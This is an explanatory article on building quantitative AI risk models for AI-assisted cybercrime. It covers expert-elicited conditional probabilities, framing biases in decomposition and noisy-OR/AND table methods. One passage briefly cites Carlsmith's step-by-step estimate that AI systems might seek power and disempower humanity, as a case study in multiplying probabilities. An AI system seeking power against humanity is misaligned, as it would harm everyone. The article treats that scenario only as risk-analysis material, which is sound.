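# Filling AI risk models with expert-elicited conditional probabilities

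## What a risk model is and which numbers it needs

A quantitative risk model is a diagram of the steps that lead from a cause to a harm, with numbers for the chance of each step and the size of the harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this engineering method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study broke the failure of a nuclear reactor into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities to estimate the chance of failure. Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI, so far mostly for computer crime. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood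 and a severity to them.

Estimation is the harder part for AI, because nobody has measured most of the quantities a model needs. For example, nobody has counted how often criminals with a given AI system break into a company of a given size. Model builders therefore ask specialists for many of the numbers, through structured procedures called expert elicitation.

Suppose, for example, that criminals make 200 attempts a year to extort money from companies by attacking their computer networks. They gain access in 20 percent of attempts, spread through the network in half of those, and succeed at extortion in 60 percent of the attempts that complete both earlier steps. Of the 200 attempts, then, 40 gain access, 20 spread and 12 end in extortion. If a successful attack costs the victim $1.5 million on average, the expected loss is $18 million a year.

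Both results are averages. Even if every input were exactly right and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the number of successes in a given year would usually fall between 6 and 18. Uncertainty about the inputs, such as whether 20 percent should be 10 or 35, adds to that variation.

### Who builds these models

Few groups do so yet. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, released a method and first results in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California,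 Berkeley, proposed a different design in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They want to model the variables that together determine whether a threat has become intolerable, and they use phishing as a case study. Members of both groups then helped write the *Open Problems* paper, which came out in September 2026. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on which type of diagram suits which kind of AI risk.

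Regulation creates part of the demand for risk estimates. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice commits developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (reviewed in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). However, Jackson and colleagues find that such rules largely leave the method of assessment open.

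### The model as a network

Both groups represent their models as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable is a node and arrows run from a node to the nodes that directly depend on it. The arrows may not form a loop. The node at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the node at its head, and a node without parents is a root node. In the extortion example, "access" is a parent of "spread," and both are parents of "extortion."

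A root node needs only a plain probability for each of its possible states. Every other node needs conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that hold on the assumption that its parents are in particular states. The full list of them, with one row for each combination of the parents' states, is the node's conditional probability table. The table for "extortion" has four rows:

| Attackers gained access? | Attackers spread? | Probability that extortion succeeds |
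|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | Cannot occur |

Only the first row here needs an expert's estimate, because an attack that fails at one step fails altogether. Other nodes can need an estimate in every row. For example, the loss from an attack might depend on the company's size, the state of its backups and whether it has insurance. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows.

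The chain rule of probability joins the tables together. Writing A for access, S for spread and E for extortion, with a vertical bar for "given that":

P(A, S, E) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(E | A, S) = 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06

Six percent of 200 attempts is 12. The rule holds for any set of events, whether or not the steps are independent, but each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A badly worded question can elicit the wrong probability. Attackers spread through the network in only 20 of the 200 attempts, so an expert asked "How often do attackers spread through the network?" could correctly answer 0.10. With 0.10 in place of 0.50, the model gives 2.4 successes and $3.6 million a year, a fifth of the correct figures, because it counts the difficulty of gaining access twice.

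Experts can't easily imagine an attack in which nine named steps have succeeded and then judge the tenth. In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues therefore ask them to condition each step only on the previous step and on what the attacker's AI system can do. This simplification is exact in the extortion example, because attackers who have spread through a network must already have gained access to it. It is an approximation when a step can succeed without all the earlier ones. An analyst can use the resulting network to calculate the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, the probability of one step given success at some other step.

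AI capability is a root node in these networks. Its states are capability levels, which SaferAI defines by the hardest task in a standard test that a system can complete. This node can be a parent of the step probabilities, the number of attackers and the size of the loss. The single figure of 0.20 for access then becomes a column with one figure for each level.

### The kinds of number

The extortion model contains a frequency (200 attempts a year), a probability for each of three steps, and a loss. An AI risk model also needs estimates of how much AI changes each of these. The value without AI assistance is the baseline, and the change AI makes to it is the uplift.

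SaferAI splits frequencies into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year, which AI could affect separately. The 200 attempts, for example, might come from 20 groups making 10 each. An AI system that makes crime easier could draw in new groups, while one that saves time could let existing groups attack more often. An expert on criminal markets may know a good deal about the first effect but very little about the second.

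For losses, the calculation needs the mean, but people tend to think of the typical case. Suppose nine attacks out of ten cost $0.5 million and the tenth costs $10.5 million. The mean is $1.5 million, as in the example, but an expert who gives the typical loss will say $0.5 million, which lowers the estimated yearly total from $18 million to $6 million.

Uplifts compound because the model multiplies its inputs. If AI assistance raised only the chance of access, from 0.20 to 0.30, there would be 18 successes and $27 million in losses. If it also raised the number of attempts from 200 to 300, there would be 27 successes and $40.5 million in losses, so two 50% increases would more than double the baseline. The two increases may not be independent, since more criminals would presumably try an attack that works more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet capture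 this link.

Experts also agree less on some kinds of numbers than on others. When nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for one of SaferAI's models, on ransomware attacks against smaller companies, their answers about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their answers about probabilities. Murray and colleagues caution that this could simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a quantity has no upper limit.

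### What evidence exists, and where it runs out

Incident records are the main source for baseline frequencies and losses. For their nine models, Murray and colleagues combined figures from the specialist press, government agencies, police forces, security vendors and consultancies, then had a specialist review each model. Much of this material covers the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI, which suits a baseline. They support this by citing GPT-4o, a leading model of May 2024, which solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Because that score is above zero, the baseline is better read as including a little help from AI than as including none.

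To test the review process, SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer was due to check, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test covered only one reviewer and deliberate errors.

The records have gaps that careful review cannot fill. Victims and security firms mostly see attacks that at least partly succeeded, but estimating the probability of a step also requires a count of those that failed. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop noted that damage estimates for cyberattacks differ widely between sources, and that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in an attack. Jackson and colleagues add that new baseline data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as attackers work AI into their ordinary operations.

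Capability tests, or benchmarks, are a different kind of evidence that is inexpensive to collect. Evaluators can run the same tasks on each new AI system, so SaferAI relies on them to estimate uplift. But Touzet and colleagues stress that a test score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk, because the harm also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. Benchmarks also don't cover every relevant skill. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for tricking people into giving up access, a common way into a network, and had to use scores on technical hacking tasks instead.

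Studies of people working with and without AI come closest to measuring uplift directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Some novices had access to large language models, and others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

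A result like this does not directly supply a value for a probability table. Multiplying a step probability of 0.50 by 4.16 gives 2.08, which is not a probability. Someone has to judge how greater accuracy on set problems would affect the chance of success in a real attempt, where a person must also obtain materials, avoid detection and recover from mistakes. Studies under more realistic conditions are slow and expensive. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use AI models or the internet alone while they attempted five practical tasks in a working laboratory over eight weeks. Its results apply to the models of mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

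Evidence from human studies of computer attacks can be very thin. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one main participant, a novice with an AI hacking tool, for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 entrants in the previous year's competition. A study this small can show in detail how a beginner learns to use such a tool, but not how much the tool would raise the success rate of criminals in general.

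Experts estimate the many values in the model that such findings don't supply directly. The ransomware model alone has ten factors, each of which needs a value at five levels of AI capability, so every expert has to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. SaferAI shortens the list by leaving out any probability whose baseline is already at least 85 percent, since AI could not raise it much further. The experts' estimates still depend on existing data. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data to start from, so the estimates are likely to be weakest for the steps where tests and incident records are missing.

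## How dividing a risk into steps changes the estimates

Before asking an expert for any estimates, a model builder has to decide how finely to divide a risk and into which categories. The extortion model has three steps but could have ten, and its losses could be sorted into three ranges or six. Experiments since the 1970s show that such choices considerably shift people's estimates, including those of specialists, even though the risk is the same and the yearly total should not change.

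SaferAI's rules of thumb are to keep a step only if failure there would end the attack, and to drop a step if another already covers its success. It splits a step into particular techniques only when that makes estimation easier, and keeps the broad step when nobody can tell which technique the attackers would use, as often happens with state groups. These rules still leave a lot to judgment. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants disagreed about how much detail a model needs, and doubted that adding detail is worthwhile while the data are so poor.

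### Branches missing from a diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, with a branch for each. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that will not start, in an experiment they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw "pruned" trees with only three of the named branches and the branch for all other problems. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. The students then divided 100 delayed trips among the branches on their tree.

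Removing a branch from the tree doesn't make its cause, such as a flat battery, any less likely, so "other" should have gained the full share that the missing branches received in the full tree. It gained only a small part of that share. The researchers also gave one of the pruned trees to professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" should become | "Other" became |
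|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned the rest to the branches that remained. Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a second study, pruning the tree also lowered people's estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

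When branches were missing from the tree, mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other," while students with the same tree moved 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, which slightly understates how well the mechanics did. With only 29 mechanics, the size of the gap is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors and still did not adjust fully.

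### Unpacking a description

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation. In *Support Theory* (1994), they argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Someone who weighs a hypothesis H against an alternative A gives H this probability:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is the support for a description, roughly the weight of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. "Death in an accident" brings less to mind than a phrase that also mentions traffic, drowning and electrocution, so people tend to give the longer phrase a higher probability even though it covers the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler called listing the cases this way "unpacking." Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

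Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital physicians at Stanford a short account of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the physicians judged the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above." The other half judged the same two diagnoses, three further ones and "none of the above." The first group gave 50 percent to everything beyond the two shared diagnoses, while the second group gave a total of 69 percent to the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second.

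The longer list may have reminded physicians of diagnoses they had overlooked, but forgetting can't explain another of the results. The researchers described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes: death in the hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent. Physicians don't forget that a patient might live for five years, but each seems to have given too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the other three. With only two possible outcomes, the estimates added up to about 100 percent. Medical students put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78 percent, and a separate group put the chance of dying there at 21 percent.

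However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people give an event and its complement sometimes add up to more than 1 and sometimes to less. There is stronger evidence that people's estimates for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. *Support Theory* found this tendency weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities, which is one reason to ask an expert how many of 200 attempts would succeed rather than how probable success is.

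### A pull toward equal shares

Another explanation, suggested by Fox and Clemen (2005) in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, is that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their stated probabilities therefore depend on how the analyst has divided up the possibilities, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. Across five studies, they found it for both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, showed it.

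The wording of a question can lead people to divide the possibilities into categories even without a list. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others for the chance that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. Answers to the first question leaned toward one-half, and answers to the second toward one-seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated this work with 603 participants and mostly reproduced the findings.

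Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, express the pull as a weighted sum of the support for an event and an equal share. Suppose, for illustration, that the equal share has a weight of 30 percent:

stated probability = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × (1 / number of categories)

Suppose an analyst asks the expert about the loss from a successful extortion attack. The expert believes that 80 percent of attacks cost under $1 million, 10 percent cost $1 million to $4 million, and 10 percent cost more. The average losses in those ranges are $0.5 million, $2 million and $9 million, so the mean is $1.5 million, as in the running example. The analyst could offer these three ranges or split the top one into four because large losses matter most. The four new ranges have average losses of $5 million, $8 million, $12 million and $22 million,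 and the expert believes their probabilities are 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent.

| | Expert's belief | Stated with three ranges | Stated with six ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| $1 million to $4 million | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Over $4 million | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 (four ranges together) |
| Mean loss per success | $1.5 million | $2.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $18 million | $26 million | $42 million |

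The expert's beliefs are the same throughout. Splitting the bottom range into four instead would have given about $20 million. Adding detail where the stakes are highest therefore raises the estimate, even though it seems the responsible thing to do.

A pull of this size would not explain the car experiment on its own. It would have lowered the students' estimate for the "other" branch from 46.8 percent to about 37 percent, but they gave it 14 percent. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations: causes that don't come to mind, unclear boundaries between categories, and the credibility of the cover story. They identified the first as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Fox and Clemen found that the earlier explanations could not fully account for partition dependence. The two effects probably operate together, so reminding experts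 of forgotten causes will reduce the error but not remove it.

### Errors along a chain

Unlike the probabilities of categories, which add up to 1, the probabilities of successive steps in an attack multiply, so small differences in the estimates compound. Ten steps at 0.9 each give an overall probability of 0.35, and ten at 0.8 give 0.11. An expert would struggle to say whether 0.9 or 0.8 is right for a step that nobody has measured, yet the results differ by a factor of three. With three steps, the results would be closer, at 0.73 and 0.51.

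The pull toward equal shares makes errors in the step estimates less likely to cancel. A question about whether a step succeeds has two possible answers, so the pull is toward 0.5, which makes estimates for likely steps too low. With the same 30 percent weight as before, an expert who believes each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9 states 0.78 for each, and the product is 0.08 instead of 0.35. Estimates for unlikely steps become too high. In the extortion model, the probabilities would go from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.29, 0.50 and 0.57, and the yearly number of successes would rise from 12 to between 16 and 17.

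A hidden common cause can distort the estimate more. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step nine times in ten, while the other half succeed one time in ten. The average chance of success at each step, taken alone, is 0.5. An expert who gives 0.5 for all ten steps implies a total of about 0.001, but the true figure is 0.17, because the attackers who survive the early steps are nearly all skilled. Conditioning each step only on the one before it, as SaferAI asks its experts to do, would give 0.08. SaferAI limits this error by building each model around one type of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-resourced states, though skill will still vary within a type.

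An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is also likely to be good at others. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Modeling these correlations properly therefore takes much more work as parameters are added, and most current models assume independence, which is a strong argument for dividing a risk into fewer steps.

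#### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Critics of stepwise estimates call these problems together the "multiple-stage fallacy." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term for listing many stages that an outcome must pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a small number. Critics argue that people who do this fail to consider what the world must be like if the earlier stages have already happened, avoid probabilities near 1, and overlook routes that skip a stage. They often cite Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's bid for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. One failed forecast proves little about a method, but a candidate who had survived four stages would clearly have more than an even chance at the fifth.

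The objection matters most for estimates of AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity into six propositions, estimated the probability of each given those before it, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 percent by 2070. That total corresponds to an average of about 0.61 per step. If each step were 0.71, the total would be 13 percent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, notes that a few of the specialists who reviewed it were reluctant to accept the decomposition and left some estimates blank.

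The extortion model leaves out a possible route to success by assuming that attackers who gain access but fail to spread never succeed. If one in ten of them found something valuable enough on the first machine to succeed anyway, the model would estimate 14 successes a year instead of 12.

Defenders of stepwise estimates can reply that the chain rule is correct, and that the errors come from answering the wrong conditional question or leaving out a route, both of which can be remedied. The direction of the error also depends on how the analyst frames the chain. *A Model-based Approach* contrasts Carlsmith's framing with one in which catastrophe follows unless people solve six technical problems in time. If each problem has a 0.61 chance of being solved, the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent. Assigning 0.61 to each of Carlsmith's six steps instead gives about 5 percent. Someone with firm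 and consistent beliefs would get the same answer from both framings, so a large gap between them shows that much of the estimate comes from the framing.

The choice between the framings partly reflects a disagreement about the world. Modeling survival as a chain of necessary conditions gives little weight to the possibility that societies will get by without a plan, as they have with earlier threats, while modeling catastrophe as a chain gives little weight to the possibility that any one of many developers might cause it. *A Model-based Approach* suggests building both kinds of model, or combining Carlsmith's six steps into about three so that the model is less likely to leave out alternative routes.

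The choice between reporting the mean and the median also matters in long chains. In the interactive model, adding uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's inputs lowered the median result from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent but hardly changed the mean. This happens because multiplying uncertain numbers produces many very low results and a few high ones. Reporting the median therefore makes greater uncertainty look like lower risk.

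Unpacking can change the steps themselves. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a critique of single-chain estimates, gives an invented example about building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If the chance that it is feasible is 0.30, and the chance that someone builds it if feasible is 0.80, the total is 24 percent. The critique then adds an incentive to build, with a probability of 0.60. The chance of a feasible system being built is 0.90 with the incentive and 0.05 without it, and the total drops to about 17 percent:

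0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.168

The two calculations imply different probabilities that someone builds the system if it is feasible (0.80 in the first and 0.56 in the second). An expert who gave both sets of numbers would have contradicted themselves. The arithmetic cannot show which set was the better judgment, so it does not support the critique's view that the second answer corrects an error in the first.

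### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

Dividing a question into steps can still improve an estimate, because errors in the separate answers can partly cancel. Suppose an event can happen under two equally likely conditions, and an expert's estimate is typically off by 0.10 whether the question is direct or about one condition. Averaging the two conditional estimates reduces the typical error to about 0.07 if the errors are independent. The gain disappears if both errors have the same source. If the conditional questions are harder, so that each answer is typically off by 0.16, the average has a typical error of about 0.11, and the direct question is better.

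Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analyzed this trade-off mathematically, treating each stated probability as a belief plus random error. They found that decomposition can make estimates more reliable, depending on how the analyst splits the problem and how noisy the component judgments are. Their analysis concerned random error, so it doesn't show that decomposition reduces a bias that affects every answer in the same way.

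Experiments have produced mixed results on whether decomposition improves estimates. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) had people estimate uncertain quantities directly and through decomposition, and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration, which is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) found a benefit when people judged the probability of an event separately under different conditions and a formula combined their answers. These tasks are very different from a ten-factor model of AI-assisted crime. The results justify decomposing a question when the parts are clearly easier to judge than the whole, which an analyst has to establish case by case.

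### Asking for the total instead

SaferAI asks experts about one step at a time and describes the AI system by its test results. In a 2026 exchange with Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described the new system to them in detail and asked them to estimate the yearly damage. They could still explain their reasoning, and even build small models of their own, so that others could check it.

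He worried mainly about what a fixed chain leaves out. Attacks that pay well attract more attackers. Companies that lose a lot of money improve their defenses, and the easiest targets run out. Governments might intervene if losses grew very large, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates the total directly can take this into account, at least roughly. In the extortion example, more attempts and easier access raised yearly losses to $40.5 million. If companies respond by cutting the chance of spreading from 0.50 to 0.40, losses are $32.4 million. Asking experts only about access and attempts would miss this difference.

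Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that their answers were easier to bring together. He cited a standard textbook on elicitation, *Uncertain Judgements*, which points to three older studies that favor decomposition, including the one by Kleinmuntz and colleagues. He conceded that their findings might not carry over to AI risk, and that SaferAI might lose what it gains from narrow questions when it combines the answers. A single total would also not show where the risk comes from, which SaferAI wants to know so that developers can decide which safeguards to build first.

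Roger thought agreement on the narrow questions was a poor reason to prefer them. He argued that if experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they disagree about the model, and an organizer who supplies the model hides that disagreement. Kryś answered that experts who disagree about a total may have different scenarios in mind, and that a narrow question makes it easier to get everyone to judge the same scenario. He acknowledged that averaging over experts' different scenarios might be an advantage, and said that SaferAI had not tested this.

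The older experiments partly support each side. A question about total damage is a packed description, and the experiments with mechanics and physicians show how easily experts discount what a description does not mention. A detailed chain addresses that problem, but its errors can compound and the analyst can also leave things out. Roger's list of feedbacks is the stronger point, because the static models lack them and Kryś agreed that this was probably their biggest drawback. Adding them would give experts more parameters to estimate. Roger said he was not confident and did not know the field well. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on AI risk. Kryś said that SaferAI would like to use both, with the direct estimates as a check on the detailed ones, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

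### Reducing the effect of the layout

An analyst can at least find out how much the layout matters by using more than one. In the loss example, half the experts could see three ranges and the other half six. Averaging the two groups' answers for losses over $4 million, 0.17 and 0.27, gives 0.22, which is still more than twice the experts' real belief of 0.10. The gap between the groups is more useful than the average. The equal share for losses over $4 million is one-third in the first layout and two-thirds in the second, so a difference of 0.10 in the answers implies a pull with a weight of 0.30. Removing it recovers the belief:

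(0.17 − 0.30 × 1/3) / 0.70 = 0.10

The correction will be less exact with real answers because it assumes that both groups hold the same beliefs and are equally biased toward giving each category the same probability. With only nine or ten experts, ordinary disagreement could easily hide a difference of 0.10. Analysts can also reduce the bias's effect by choosing categories that they expect to be about equally likely, but this does not help with rare and very large losses.

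Every list of causes needs an "other" branch for the chance that an unlisted cause produces the event, which modelers call the leak probability. The students in the car experiment had such a branch but gave it too little probability, so including one is not enough. An expert should also write down several things that belong in "other" before estimating its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advise physicians to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else.

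Different experts can also work from different layouts of a chain. Some might estimate three broad steps and others ten narrow ones, or some might judge the chance that the attack succeeds and others the chance that the defenders stop it. Jackson and colleagues favor running several models with different structures for much the same reason. They add that two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and a decision may require only that ranking.

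The direct estimate that Roger recommends adds one question per expert. The best time to ask it is before the expert sees the diagram, because people who saw a pruned fault tree also lowered their estimate of the total. If an expert first says $30 million a year and later gives step estimates that multiply out to $18 million, the analyst can ask what accounts for the other $12 million. The answer might be a route missing from the diagram, a reaction by attackers or defenders, or a guess that the expert no longer believes.

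## Filling a conditional probability table with few questions

Even a simple diagram can need more numbers than any expert could supply. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents has a table of 32 rows, and one with ten parents has 1,024. If a node and its three parents each have five states, from very low to very high, the table has 125 rows. Each row needs four probabilities, since the fifth can be calculated from the others, so the whole table needs 500. Murray and colleagues report that a single SaferAI model, with 50 or so estimates per expert, already takes up to a month of part-time work.

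Experts also fill in long tables inconsistently. Das (2004), in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, argues that an expert's consecutive answers will mostly be consistent but that answers given far apart will not, because boredom and fatigue change the expert's criteria. Some rows also describe situations that nobody has encountered, such as Das's example of a company with very high morale, untrained staff and incompetent managers. An expert asked how efficient such a company would be has no cases to recall and struggles to imagine one.

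One approach is to make each question quicker to answer. For a model of cancer treatment, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, had specialists mark their answers on a scale labeled with both words and numbers, and obtained many probabilities in little time. This can make a table of moderate size manageable, but not one with many parents, because each parent doubles the table's size. The alternative is to assume that the table follows a pattern, so that a few answers determine all its rows, though the accuracy of those rows then depends on how well the assumption holds.

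### Causes that work separately

Suppose a company may have either of two weaknesses that let attackers in. The pattern called noisy-OR applies when each cause can produce the effect by itself and does so independently of the others. The expert gives a link probability for each cause, which is the chance that it produces the effect, and a leak probability for the unlisted causes. The effect fails to occur only if the leak and every cause that is present all fail to produce it, so the chances of failure multiply:

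P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − link 1) × (1 − link 2) × …

The product includes only the causes that are present. With a leak of 0.05 and links of 0.2 and 0.3, a company with both weaknesses has a probability of access of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.468. If 40 percent of companies have the first weakness and 30 percent have the second, independently, the average across companies is about 0.20, the figure for access in the extortion model. Five causes require six numbers instead of 32, and ten require 11 instead of 1,024.

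The wording of the question changes the answer. An expert asked "How likely is access if the company has only the first weakness?" should include the unlisted routes and answer 0.24 instead of 0.20. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) gives a formula that removes the leak from such answers so that it counts only once. If 0.2 and 0.3 were the answers to this question for the two weaknesses, the probability of access with both would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) / 0.95 = 0.411. An analyst who assumed those answers excluded the unlisted routes would overstate this probability by 0.057.

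Noisy-OR is wrong when the causes share a mechanism. If the same monitoring system stops attackers whichever weakness they use, the second weakness adds less than the formula implies. In the extreme case, the first weakness lets in only attackers who could have used the second anyway, and the probability with both weaknesses is 0.335. The formula also cannot represent a parent that makes the effect less likely, such as a good defense, unless the analyst redefines the parent as the absence of that defense.

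Noisy-MAX extends the idea to effects with several levels. The effect takes the highest level that any one cause produces. Henrion used it to model four levels of tissue damage in apple trees with three possible causes, and needed 10 numbers instead of 54. Under this rule, three disorders that each cause moderate damage together produce only moderate damage. That is a poor assumption for financial losses, since a shutdown costing $1 million and a data theft costing $1 million together cost $2 million.

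### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Suppose an AI system helps attackers gain access only if it can both find a flaw and exploit it. An expert puts the probability of access at 0.20 if the system has neither ability, 0.22 if it has only one, and 0.60 if it has both. A noisy-OR built from the first three rows gives 1 − (0.78 × 0.78) / 0.80 = 0.24 for the fourth, so the row that matters most is wrong even though the expert answered every question correctly. In the extortion model, an access probability of 0.60 means 36 successes and $54 million a year, while 0.24 means about 14 successes and $22 million.

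Noisy-AND is the pattern for requirements. *Canonical Models*, a set of slides on these methods, derives it by reversing the states of every node and applying noisy-OR to failure. Each missing requirement becomes a possible cause of failure, and the leak becomes the chance of failing even with every requirement met:

P(success) = (1 − leak) × (1 − block 1) × (1 − block 2) × …

Here "block" is the probability that the absence of a requirement prevents success, and the product includes only the missing requirements. The formula needs as many numbers as noisy-OR. To match the expert's figures for one ability and for both, the leak must be 0.40 and each block 0.63. But the formula then gives 0.08 for a system with neither ability. The true figure is 0.20, because attackers can get in without AI.

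Combining the two patterns works better here. The analyst adds a node for "the system has both abilities" and makes it the only listed cause in a noisy-OR with a leak of 0.20 and a link of 0.50. This gives 0.60 with both abilities and 0.20 otherwise, close to all four of the expert's figures. However, the analyst has to suspect the interaction first. One extra question can help find it: the analyst asks for the probability when every cause is present and compares the answer with the formula's result. For a node with five parents, this makes seven questions in total.

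### Interpolating between known rows

Interpolation starts from the extremes instead. The expert describes the best and worst cases and says how much each parent matters, and a formula fills in the rows between them. For a yes-or-no node:

P(row) = P(lowest row) + w × (P(highest row) − P(lowest row))

The row's weight, w, is the sum of the weights of the parents that are present. The weights of all the parents add up to 1. The table below applies this formula and noisy-OR to both examples. The two weaknesses have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two abilities have equal weights.

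| Parents present | Weaknesses: noisy-OR | Weaknesses: interpolation | Abilities: expert's belief | Abilities: noisy-OR | Abilities: interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Second only | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

For separate weaknesses, the choice of method hardly matters. For abilities that are dangerous only together, interpolation gets the dangerous row right because the expert supplied it, but it nearly doubles the estimated risk from a system with only one ability. A developer might therefore restrict a fairly harmless system if it relies on interpolation, or release a dangerous one if it relies on noisy-OR.

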